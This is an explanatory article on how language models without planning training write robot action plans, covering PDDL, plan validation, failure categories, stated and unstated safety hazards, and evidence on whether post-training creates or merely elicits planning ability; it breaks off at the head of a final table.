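# How well untuned language models plan, and what they know about safety

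## What is an untuned language model, and what makes a plan valid and safe?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. If you describe a kitchen to one and ask it to clear the table, it will write a list of steps. This list is a plan, a sequence of actions that should take the world from its present state to a goal. Engineers now connect such plans to robots, including robots meant for homes and hospitals. Models that haven't been trained for planning often write plans that miss the goal or include a step the robot cannot perform, and sometimes a plan reaches the goal but hurts someone in the process.

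On a robot, the work usually splits into two layers. The language model breaks the goal into ordered steps and passes the plan to a low-level controller (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*). The controller turns a step such as "pick up block C" into movement, setting where the arm goes and when the gripper closes. It does not check whether the step is a good idea. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent a small desktop robot arm one plan that kept a safety rule and one that broke it. The arm carried out both, and the second ended in a collision between blocks. An error in the plan will therefore reach the physical world unless something between the model and the controller stops it.

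### Why use a language model at all?

Classical planners, which are programs that find plans by systematic search, have existed for decades and work well. Their main drawback is that they need a complete formal model of the situation, written by someone who knows the notation. Language models can start from ordinary language, incomplete specifications and unfamiliar settings without that engineering. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) singles out this advantage.

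Fan and colleagues also argue from speed. Search time grows exponentially with problem size, and with a limit of 300 seconds the planner OPTIC solved only 45.8% of their block-stacking problems and 64.6% of their robot-gripper problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all of them. This argument looks weaker than the first. Corrêa and colleagues gave their classical planners thirty minutes per task on 360 newly made tasks, and the best planner solved 234, nearly as many as the 245 solved by the best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The classical planners ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips.

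A language model is neither *sound* (it may return an invalid plan) nor *complete* (it may fail to find a plan where one exists). Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a full formal description of the problem, but much of the research gives that up. All three groups gave their models such a description because no program could check the answer without one.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained for planning

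A base model has been trained only to predict text. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow requests in general, which includes answering questions, keeping to a format and holding a conversation. Post-training is all training that comes after text prediction. A model trained for planning has had narrower post-training, using example plans or rewards for good ones. SafeGen-LLM, which learned from machine-checked plans, is one such model.

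An *untuned* model has had no training for planning or for safety-critical decisions. It can be a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and the difference affects how to interpret its failures. A base model that answers a planning request with chatter may not have treated the text as a request. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to follow requests, so the same chatter is stronger evidence that it plans poorly.

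It is often hard to tell whether a model is untuned. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of openly released models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the report, pre-training covered about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and included synthetic question-and-answer pairs and instructions, so even the base models were trained on a great many instructions. The full post-training had four stages, and the report says the last one rewarded the model on more than 20 general kinds of task, including instruction following, format following and "agent capabilities". Smaller models in the family were trained partly to imitate larger ones. These models were therefore trained on tasks related to robot planning, though not on robot planning itself. Outsiders cannot check how closed models such as GPT-5 were trained, so "untuned" is best read as "with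 no documented planning training".

Papers also use the word "pretrained" loosely, which affects how one reads their results. Fan and colleagues write that base models without post-training plan badly and cannot guarantee safety, and they report results for three "Pretrained" models. But according to their footnotes, the Mistral-7B and Llama-8B files are both "instruct" versions, which means they are instruction-tuned.

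The third, Qwen3-14B, takes more checking, because its file name carries no such word. Qwen's convention is that the plain name belongs to the post-trained model, while the one with text prediction only has "-Base" at the end. Other pages bear this out:

- Qwen's own card for Qwen3-8B-Base gives pretraining as its only training stage.
- The card for OpenPipe's *Qwen3-14B-Instruct*, a lightly modified copy of Qwen3-14B, gives "Pretraining & Post-training" and names Qwen3-14B-Base as the model underneath.
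- The software company Unsloth, which packaged the file that Fan and colleagues used, keeps the word "Base" when it repackages a base model, as in Unsloth's *Qwen3-8B-Base-bnb-4bit*.

The file in SafeGen-LLM lacks the word "Base", so it is almost certainly the post-trained model, like the other two. The paper's "Pretrained" results therefore describe instruction-tuned models before any planning training, and they don't show how a true base model would do. The Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested are also instruction-tuned or "thinking" variants.

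Even a "Base" label does not always settle whether a model is untuned. In a question to the Qwen team on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user pointed out that the card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a later model, describes it as pre-trained only but also lists post-training among its stages.

### What a planning problem consists of

To say that a plan is wrong, one needs an exact statement of the problem. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. It splits the description into two files. The domain file holds what is true of every problem of a kind: the types of object, the relations between them and the available actions. The task file holds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In symbols, a planning problem is

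$$\Pi = \langle F, A, I, G \rangle$$

where $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the facts that are true at the start, and $G$ the goal. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects $\mathrm{eff}(a)$, which change the facts.

Blocksworld, the oldest toy domain in the field, makes this concrete. Suppose there are three blocks. B stands on C, and C stands on the table. A stands on the table by itself and is fragile. The goal is to have C on top of B, and nothing may ever rest on A. A robot hand can hold one block at a time, and it has four actions:

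| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| put-down(x) | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| unstack(x, y) | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |
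| stack(x, y) | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |

"Clear" means that nothing is on top. At the start A and B are clear and C is not.

A plan is a finite list of actions $\pi = [a_1, \dots, a_n]$. Carrying it out produces a chain of states. It begins at $s_0 = I$, and each action leads to the next state, provided that its preconditions hold:

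$$s_i = M(s_{i-1}, a_i) \quad \text{if } s_{i-1} \models \mathrm{pre}(a_i)$$

Here $M$ is the rule that applies the effects, and $\models$ means "satisfies". If the preconditions do not hold, there is no next state and the plan stops. The plan reaches the goal if $s_n \models G$. Zhang and colleagues call a plan *feasible* when every action can be carried out in turn and the last state meets the goal. A plan whose actions can all be carried out is therefore not feasible if it ends one step short of the goal.

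The rule about block A is not a goal, because it concerns the whole journey and not just the end of it. PDDL3, a later version of the language, has a field for such rules. For the example the constraint reads

`(always (forall (?y - block) (not (on ?y A))))`

In terms of states, this means that for every $i$ from $0$ to $n$ and every block $y$, the fact $\mathrm{on}(y, A)$ is false in $s_i$. A plan that puts B on A and later lifts it off breaks the constraint, even if nothing is on A in the final state.

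PDDL3 has other operators for other kinds of rule. The rules in the block problems that Fan and colleagues generated are mostly about order, for instance that one block must reach the table before another. In another of their domains, about a worker with spanners, a constraint allows each worker to enter the tool shed at most once.

With a set of constraints $C$ added, the task of safe planning is to

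$$\text{find } \pi \text{ such that } s_n \models G \ \text{ and } \ \pi \models C$$

Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. A validator is a program that takes the domain, the task and the plan, applies the actions one at a time and reports the first error. The usual validator is VAL, which Fan and colleagues and Corrêa and colleagues both used. Discarding every plan that VAL rejects makes the planner sound with respect to the formal description, but not complete, because VAL cannot supply a plan that the model failed to find.

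### Five answers to the block problem

Fan and colleagues sort VAL's reports into five outcomes. Here is one answer of each kind to the block problem.

| Answer | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "First I would move B out of the way, and then C can go on top of it." | VAL finds no actions to run | Format error |
| pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | C is not clear, so the first action fails | Precondition violation |
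| unstack(B, C), put-down(B) | Both actions work, but C is still on the table | Goal not satisfied |
| unstack(B, C), stack(B, A), pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | C ends up on B, but B has been on A since the second action | Safety constraint violation |
| unstack(B, C), put-down(B), pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | C ends up on B and nothing touches A | Success |

The last two plans differ in a single action. Both achieve the goal of putting C on B, and they are equally long, so the constraint is the only reason to choose the safe one.

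A person reading the first answer would say it has the right idea, which is to move B out of the way and then put C on B. VAL rejects it because it is written in prose. A format error therefore shows that the model did not produce a plan in the required notation, but it is very little evidence about whether the model could have worked one out.

Fan and colleagues' category of format errors is wider still, because it also includes plans that name an action or object the domain does not define. If a model writes slide(B, C), the plan counts as a format error even though the syntax is correct and the real problem is that this robot cannot slide anything. A high rate of format errors can therefore mean that a model writes conversational text when it should list actions, or that it invents actions, and the rate alone does not show which.

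Each plan also gets only one label. If a plan begins with pick-up(C) and later stacks B on A, VAL stops at the first action and labels the plan a precondition violation, so the danger to A is not counted. A model whose plans nearly all fail early will therefore show very few safety violations, and Fan and colleagues warn against interpreting that low count as safety awareness.

The introduction to *SafeGen-LLM* uses different terms, which it does not define. It says that untrained models may write plans that are "semantically incorrect" or "action-infeasible", or that violate safety constraints. These terms correspond roughly to the five outcomes as follows.

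*Action-infeasible* plans contain a step that cannot happen, because of either a precondition violation or a format error caused by an invented action. Where the rules are written down, *unsafe* plans are those with constraint violations.

*Semantically incorrect* plans do not achieve the task's intended goal. In the third answer, every step works but the job is not done. A semantically incorrect plan can still pass validation, though. Suppose the task file listed only "B is on the table" as the goal, when the person asking wanted C on B. The third answer would then count as a success, because a validator checks the plan against the formal description, not whether the description is right. None of the three terms applies to prose answers, since they contain no plan to judge.

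### Stated constraints and unstated hazards

In the block problem, the model receives the rule, a *stated constraint*, along with the task. Most dangers in a home or a hospital don't come with a rule. A danger that the model has to infer from the situation is an *unstated hazard*. Zhang and colleagues give the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." The instruction is not harmful, so a filter for harmful requests would let it through. A robot that puts the knife on the table has done as asked, but the child can now reach the knife. In the safe plan, the robot opens a drawer, puts the knife inside and closes the drawer.

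One can turn the block problem into a problem of this kind by deleting the constraint and leaving in the fact that A is fragile. The fourth answer now passes every check in the task as given, and A may still break. To detect this the evaluator needs a second description that the model never sees. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, DESPITE, in this way. The model's version of each task includes the telling facts, such as that a child is near the table. The hidden version adds a danger counter $d$, which starts at zero, and marks certain actions as dangerous under certain conditions:

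$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } a_i \text{ is a danger action and } s_{i-1} \models c_a \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a = a_i$, $c_a$ is the condition under which that action does harm and $\delta_a$ is the amount it adds. For the blocks, the danger action is stack(x, y), its condition is that y is fragile, and it adds one. The fourth answer ends with $d = 1$ and the fifth with $d = 0$. DESPITE tolerates no danger at all, so the fourth fails.

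The two papers also define "safe" differently, so their safety percentages can't be compared directly. For Fan and colleagues, a plan is safe if it breaks no constraint, whether or not it reaches the goal. The third block answer is safe by that definition, and so is an empty plan. Zhang and colleagues count a plan as safe only if it is also feasible, so the third answer fails. A model that cannot plan will score badly on their safety rate however careful its plans are, so they added a separate measure, safety intention, which ignores whether the plan can be executed.

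An unstated hazard requires a judgement that a stated constraint does not, because the model and the evaluator have no explicit rule in common. Somebody has to decide that the danger is real and that a sensible planner would have seen it. In DESPITE, a language model drafted the dangers, and human annotators reviewed every task that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 32.6% of these tasks, including 55.1% of those that came from a database of social norms. The filter was strict, but the rejections also suggest that the drafts often described dangers people did not find convincing.

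The distinction affects how to interpret a failure. If a model stacks B on A when the prompt states the rule, it may have lost track of where the blocks were or put the goal ahead of the rule, but it had been given the rule. If the prompt gives only the word "fragile", the model may also have failed to connect fragility with the weight of a block.

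## How do plans from untuned models fail?

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of untuned planners. It tested GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, on planning 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk, without further training. Because these were text-completion models, each prompt gave one task with its finished plan, then the name of a new task, and the model continued the pattern.

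The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulator in which a figure in a house can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking to a place or opening something. Huang and colleagues scored the plans on *executability* and *correctness*. Executability is the share of plans that the simulator can read and run with every precondition met, averaged over seven houses. For correctness, ten annotators answered yes or no to whether the listed steps would complete the task.

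### Sensible plans that could not run

Plans from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), scored 77.9% on correctness. Plans written by people scored 70.1%, although they had to use a restricted vocabulary. But the simulator could run only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans.

Small models produced executable plans more often than large models, but correct ones less often. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 39.4% executability and 29.3% correctness. Most of the small models' executable plans repeated the example from the prompt, which was already executable, instead of addressing the new task. For the task "Go to sleep", GPT-2 wrote the single step "Go to bed". Annotators sometimes accepted such answers because they also overlooked the steps in between, so the correctness scores are probably too high.

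Large models often failed over wording, and Huang and colleagues give three reasons why a sentence could not be matched to an action:

- It did not follow the expected pattern. "I first walk to the bedroom" fails where the simulator needs "walk to" and a place.
- It used words the simulator lacks, as in "microwave the chocolate milk".
- It used an ambiguous word, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV".

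Their remedy was to translate each step as the model wrote it. The planning model first proposes several phrases for the next step. A second, smaller language model turns each phrase, and each of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then scores every pairing of a proposed phrase $\hat a$ with an allowed step $a$:

$$\text{score}(\hat a, a) = C\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta\, P(\hat a)$$

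Here $f$ is the conversion into numbers, $C$ measures how similar two meanings are, $P$ is the average log-probability that the planning model assigned to the words of the phrase, and $\beta$ sets the weight of $P$. The allowed step with the best score is added to both the plan and the prompt, so the model continues from a step that the simulator recognises. If the best score is too low, the plan ends. The example in the prompt also changed, to the known task with the most similar name.

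Translating each step into the simulator's own vocabulary raised executability from 18.1% to 78.6% for Codex and from 7.8% to 73.1% for GPT-3. The remaining failures must have had causes other than vocabulary, such as a plan that skipped opening the fridge.

Correctness fell from 64.9% to 54.9% for Codex and from 77.9% to 66.1% for GPT-3. Some steps combined several actions ("brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste"), so no single action matched them well. Other plans stopped early because VirtualHome has no action for something the task needs. The standard errors on these scores run from 5 to 8 points, so neither drop is much larger than the noise. The loss is believable because both models' scores fell and the causes were visible in the plans, but its size is uncertain.

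### The same models fail differently in different domains

The models in that experiment never saw a list of allowed actions or a description of the house. Fan and colleagues gave their models both. The prompt held the full PDDL domain and problem, including the safety constraints, with an instruction to write only plan steps, one per line. Besides Blocksworld, the domains were Ferry (a boat carries cars between places), Grippers (a robot with two grippers moves objects between rooms) and Spanner (a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts). These are the results before any planning training, in per cent:

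| Model | Domain | Success | Format error | Precondition violation | Safety violation | Goal not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Blocksworld | 2 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Ferry | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grippers | 2 | 0 | 46 | 46 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Spanner | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | Blocksworld | 0 | 78 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | Ferry | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
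| Llama-8B | Grippers | 0 | 42 | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | Spanner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each domain had 50 test problems, so one correct plan counts for 2%. The two models together solved two problems out of 400. The problems were small, with either three to six blocks or two to three cars and at most four places.

The type of failure depends on both the model and the domain. In Spanner, every Llama plan had a format error, while nearly every Qwen plan broke a precondition. Under the same instructions, Qwen wrote readable plans for Grippers but almost none for Blocksworld. Format errors include both chatter and orderly lists of actions the worker cannot do, so Llama's Spanner plans may have been either.

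The set-up also made the task harder. Fan and colleagues used versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, gave no worked example, and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. Their prompt forbade explanations, so a model that followed it could not write out its reasoning. Qwen3 models can produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer, but Fan and colleagues do not report whether this mode was on. If it was, the token limit may have cut off some answers before the plan began. But that would not explain why the format errors disappear in Grippers.

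### Early failures hide dangerous ones

Qwen3-14B has a safety violation rate of 0% in Blocksworld and 46% in Grippers. It would be a mistake to conclude that it is safe with blocks and reckless with grippers, because a plan that fails earlier never counts as unsafe. If $r$ is the share of plans that clear both hurdles, format and preconditions, and $u$ the share of those that break a safety rule, the rate in the table is

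$$v = r \cdot u$$

For Grippers, $r$ is 54% and $u$ is 85%, since 23 of the 27 plans that got that far broke the rule. For Blocksworld, $r$ is 4%, so the reported 0% is based on two plans.

The other rows are even less informative. In Ferry and Spanner, no plan from either model met both conditions, so $u$ is undefined and the zeros in the table are not evidence of safety. Of the 400 plans, 37 got far enough to show a safety violation, and 31 of them did. Nearly all of these come from Grippers, where the published example of a rule forbids one gripper from ever carrying anything. A robot that uses both grippers will break such a rule, so 31 out of 37 is a poor guide to how often the models would break other kinds of rules.

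If a model learned to respect preconditions and changed in no other way, its reported rate of safety violations, $v$, would probably rise, so using $v$ to track progress could be misleading.

Evaluators can't easily avoid the problem by checking the rest of a failed plan. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) point out that an invalid action leaves the next state undefined, so the errors after it may only be its consequences. Their program therefore ignores everything after the first invalid action. Zhang and colleagues' safety intention measure instead assumes the missing preconditions are met, so its results apply to a world that the plan could not have produced.

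### Missing steps, extra steps and the wrong order

An action's preconditions usually go unmet because the plan leaves something out. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 100 household plans from ProgPrompt, an earlier method that prompts a model to write its plan as a program. Sixty failed when the robot tried to grab something, 21 when it tried to put something into a container, and ten when it tried to put something back. The robot's hands were already full, it was not next to the object, or the container was closed. Formatting and invented objects were not the cause.

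Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, tried to count such mistakes in plans from five small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) by comparing each plan with a reference plan on 71 VirtualHome tasks. On average, a plan was missing about 10 of the reference actions, contained 7.5 to 10.5 actions not in the reference, and had 14 to 18 ordering errors.

These counts overstate how many separate mistakes the models made. With $g_i$ for the $i$-th action of the generated plan, $r_i$ for the $i$-th action of the reference, and $m$ and $n$ for their lengths, the order count is

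$$\sum_{i=1}^{\min(m,n)} \mathbf{1}[g_i \neq r_i] + \max(0, m-n)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference is "walk to kitchen, open fridge, grab milk, close fridge" and the model leaves out only the walk. The remaining three actions are in the right order, but each has moved up one place, so the formula gives three order errors on top of one missing action.

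The count of missing actions has a different weakness, which is that a step in different words would count as one action missing and one extra, because the comparison only changed capitals to lower case and removed prepositions. The count lies between 10.2 and 10.3 for all five models, while human-written plans in Huang and colleagues' tests averaged only 9.7 steps. If the reference plans here were of similar length, the small models matched almost none of their actions. The plans may have been that bad, but even when Huang and colleagues compared different people's programs for the same task, the overlap never exceeded 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *VerifyLLM* figures show that small models' plans look very different from the reference plans, but they are weak evidence about which kind of error is the most common.

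### Omitted objects

A plan can also involve the wrong object. In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) studied instructions whose objects are clear only from earlier conversation. In their example, "the heated one" meant a potato, but the planner picked a plate. They kept only tasks that Llama 3.1 8B had completed from the original, clear instructions, so the model could do the tasks themselves. They then rewrote each task as a dialogue, with references that ranged from explicit to vague.

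The planners ran under SayCan, which weighs the model's suggestions by how feasible each step is. Jiang and colleagues sorted failures into *object omission*, where the planner misses the object the person meant, and *execution error*, where it has the right object but cannot complete the sequence of actions.

| Model | References | Object omission | Execution error | Execution errors among plans with the right object |
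|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Explicit | 7.1% | 47.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Vague | 46.2% | 29.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 22.6% | 30.5% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vague | 53.9% | 24.0% | 52% |

The last column follows from the two before it by division. Among plans with the right object, execution was slightly worse with vague instructions for GPT-4o-mini and clearly worse for Llama. The published execution error rate falls for both models because fewer plans got far enough to have an execution error, just as few Blocksworld plans got far enough to have a safety violation.

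Omissions matter for safety because the resulting plan may be perfectly executable. A robot that heats the wrong container breaks no precondition.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, the model found the right object once a person prompted it to think about the phrase. So they had the model restate the instruction clearly before planning, which reduced Llama's omissions under vague references from 53.9% to 40.1%. Some omissions therefore came from having to interpret the instruction and plan at the same time, but most remained.

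### How much of this is formatting?

If untuned models fail mostly because they don't know the notation, the problem is easy to fix and their low scores understate how well they can plan. Constrained decoding is one way to test this. As the model writes, a program blocks every next token that would break the required grammar, so the model can't switch to prose.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested grammar enforcement with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 household tasks. With or without the grammar, the model solved none of the tasks and 1% of its plans ran. Most of its answers were already well-formed without the grammar, so the grammar had little to correct.

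A second experiment, on 342 VirtualHome tasks with the older Llama 3 8B, had a stranger result:

| Method | Plans that run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Free output | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Grammar enforced | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Grammar, preconditions and goals enforced | 97.7% | 90.4% |
| Search with the same rules and no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |

When only the grammar was enforced, the model tended to produce the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Notation may still have mattered, because blocking tokens can push a model into answers it would otherwise rarely give. Before the constraints were added, 22.3% of the model's answers contained malformed output or invented items, while almost 79% of the tasks failed. Even if fixing those errors had produced a good plan every time, most of the failures would remain.

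Most of the planning in the third row came from the rules, so that result doesn't prove that the model could plan all along. In the fourth row, a plain search program using the same rules and no language model solved nearly as many tasks.

*SafeGen-LLM* also tested the untuned Qwen3-14B with SafePilot, a program that finds the errors in a plan and prompts the model to try again. Success rose from 2% to 50% in Blocksworld, where 90% of the first answers had been format errors, and it also rose to 50% in Grippers. In Ferry and Spanner, where most errors had been precondition violations, success stayed at zero even after an average of five retries. Feedback thus fixed many badly written plans but didn't help in the two domains where the model could write actions but couldn't put them in a workable order. Similarly, supervised training later removed every format error, but Llama-8B still violated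 preconditions in 38% of its Blocksworld plans.

Worked examples are another way to teach the notation. Kumar and Cohen tested DeepSeek V3, a much larger model from late 2024, on 100 problems in each of several domains. They included up to 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems in the prompt. With these examples, the success rate in Blocksworld rose from 10% to 32%. On an eight-by-eight grid, where the model had to find its way from one room to another, the rate rose from 0% to 9%, and only 21% of the plans stayed on the grid without passing through walls.

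Shorter examples worked better when they addressed the model's actual mistakes. Kumar and Cohen had the model write out its reasoning as a structured trace, found the first wrong step in each of 60 practice problems, and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. With about 2,000 characters of such corrections, success reached 89% on the grid and 66% in Blocksworld, though the trace format alone had already brought Blocksworld to 48%. On the grid, the model had not reliably known which moves were legal from a given square, and complete solutions leave the model to work that out.

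A model's skill with the notation also doesn't always match its skill at planning. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), most of the 20 models could write a PDDL problem file that a program could read, but struggled to produce plans. The smallest, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, scored close to zero on writing PDDL but still ranked among the top five for planning, which suggests that planning scores were low overall. In *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025), forcing medium-sized open models to follow the PDDL grammar did not help them write problem descriptions, though each experiment was run only once.

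More capable models can still ignore a requested format. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning under constraints written in ordinary language, counts the plans that did not use the required action format. The share was between 0% and 3% for OpenAI's o3 and at least 10% in every case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Claude's share rose from 36% with one constraint to 96% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the format in four domains but not in at least 70% of its plans in the fifth. Before checking the plans, the researchers replaced each action that broke the format with the nearest permitted one, much as Huang and colleagues had done three years earlier. Without this step, a strict validator would have rejected almost all of Claude's Sokoban plans with ten constraints without testing whether they worked.

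Format errors cause few of the failures of 2026 models on at least one benchmark. *PlanningBench* (2026), whose problems mostly involve schedules, allocations and calculations, assigns one main cause to each failed answer, excluding refusals and blank answers. Format errors caused 0.7% to 3.4% of failures, depending on the model, and wrong calculations or assignments caused 60.9% to 83.5%. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each model failed, and the problems are quite different from robot control. The category closest to safety, omitting a required constraint or detail, was the main cause of 19.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, the highest share of any model tested.

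## Do untuned models lack planning ability, or fail to show it?

Qwen3-14B wrote a correct plan for one of the 50 Blocksworld problems that Fan and colleagues gave it. Perhaps it cannot plan and got lucky once, or perhaps it can plan but rarely does because most of its answers go wrong in other ways. The first reading fits the *creation hypothesis*, that post-training gives the model an ability to plan that it did not have. The second fits the *reliability hypothesis*, that the model gains the ability by learning to predict text, and post-training makes it use the ability on most tries instead of a few.

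The hypotheses make different predictions about a model before post-training. If the ability doesn't exist yet, correct plans should stay about as rare as lucky guesses, regardless of how many attempts the model makes or what method is used to elicit them. If the ability does exist, repeated attempts should produce correct plans for many different problems, and the network may show internal signs of looking ahead.

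The evidence mostly favours the reliability hypothesis for mathematics and short computer programs. There is less evidence about action plans, and some of it counts against the hypothesis.

### A base model that plans towards the wrong word

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for such signs in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They use "planning" in a narrower sense than writing an action plan, to mean that a model chooses a later word in advance and then chooses the words in between to lead to it. For example, a model that plans a rhyming line picks "rabbit" first and builds the line towards it, while one that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

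To detect this, they used a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features. A feature counts as planning if it meets two conditions:

- It raises the probability of a word that the model writes only later.
- Suppressing it early changes the next word and at least one of the words in between, and the later word disappears from the answer.

They ran this test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved, and could label 24 of them. That version had planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven (54%) of the 13 planning tasks.

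The base model often planned on these tasks too, though the paper gives no count. One task asked for a formula that needs the number 2 near its end. Both the base and instruction-tuned models planned for the "2", but the base model also planned for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it followed that plan. When the researchers suppressed the plan for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula, as the reliability hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis fits less well with a second task, arranging digits into the largest possible number. The instruction-tuned model planned for "sort", while the base model planned for "max" and showed no sign of planning for "sort".

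The sample is small, and the way the researchers selected it favours the instruction-tuned version. That version scored 100% because they kept only tasks it had solved, which excluded any task that only the base model could solve. The base model's seven out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 77%. The contrast between the two groups of tasks is harder to attribute to chance. If the base model's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have landed in the planning group only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning tasks may have been harder.

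### Trying the same problem many times

A more direct test is to let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any answer is correct. The name for this score is *pass@k*, where $k$ is the number of tries. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 2%, the score is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. On a benchmark of $N$ problems with chances $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the score is the average:

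$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A model's average score on a single try does not determine how many problems it can solve in many tries. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 50 problems scores 2% on one try, on average, and so does a model that always solves one of them and never solves the rest. After a hundred tries at each problem, the first model will have solved about 87% of them at least once, and the second still only 2%. Qwen3-14B's single correct Blocksworld plan is compatible with either pattern.

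A high pass@k can also come from guessing, especially on small planning problems. Take the block problem in which C must go on B and nothing may rest on A. A program that picks legal moves at random, without planning, has two options for the first move and, while it stays on the right path, three for each of the next three. It therefore has a 1 in 54 chance of finding the safe four-step plan on each try, and about an 85% chance of finding it within a hundred tries. Success within a hundred tries is much stronger evidence of planning ability when the plan is long. With three options at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, so finding a correct one is unlikely to be luck unless a great many of them work.

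In practice, pass@k is only as useful as the checker that picks out the correct answer. A model with a 2% chance of success per try writes about 98 bad plans in every hundred. VAL can pick out the good ones, but not when the danger is a hazard that the task description leaves out.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Most of the debate about pass@k concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in which a program rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained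 version at 128 tries.

During one training run, the share of training problems the model solved in a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find, but less able to find some rarer ones.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one answer had valid reasoning throughout. They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

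Their results don't mean that all post-training works this way. When a small model learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger one, it scored well above the base model, however many tries each was given. Training on another system's solutions can add something new, and SafeGen-LLM had training of this general kind. Also, only the mathematics experiments started from true base models, while those on programming and on problems with images started from models that had already had some post-training.

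Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without any training, a checker or hundreds of separate answers. If training mainly makes likely answers more likely, a program should be able to do that directly. Where $p(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to a whole answer $x$, they draw answers in proportion to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \quad \alpha = 4$$

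This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, a low *temperature*, which sharpens the choice of each word separately. Suppose a model can write only three answers: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. The most likely answer is "ab", but the more likely first word is "b". At a low temperature with the same exponent, the model starts with "b" 84% of the time, so it writes "ab" only 16% of the time. Karan and Du's rule applies the exponent to whole answers, which raises that to 61%.

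Computing this exactly would mean comparing every possible answer, so the method approximates it. The model writes a stretch of text, the program picks a random point in it, and the model rewrites everything after that point. The more probable the new version is relative to the old one, the more likely the program is to keep it. The program does this ten times for every 192 tokens.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with one final answer. The last column shows the same models after Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The GRPO training used only mathematics problems.

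| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
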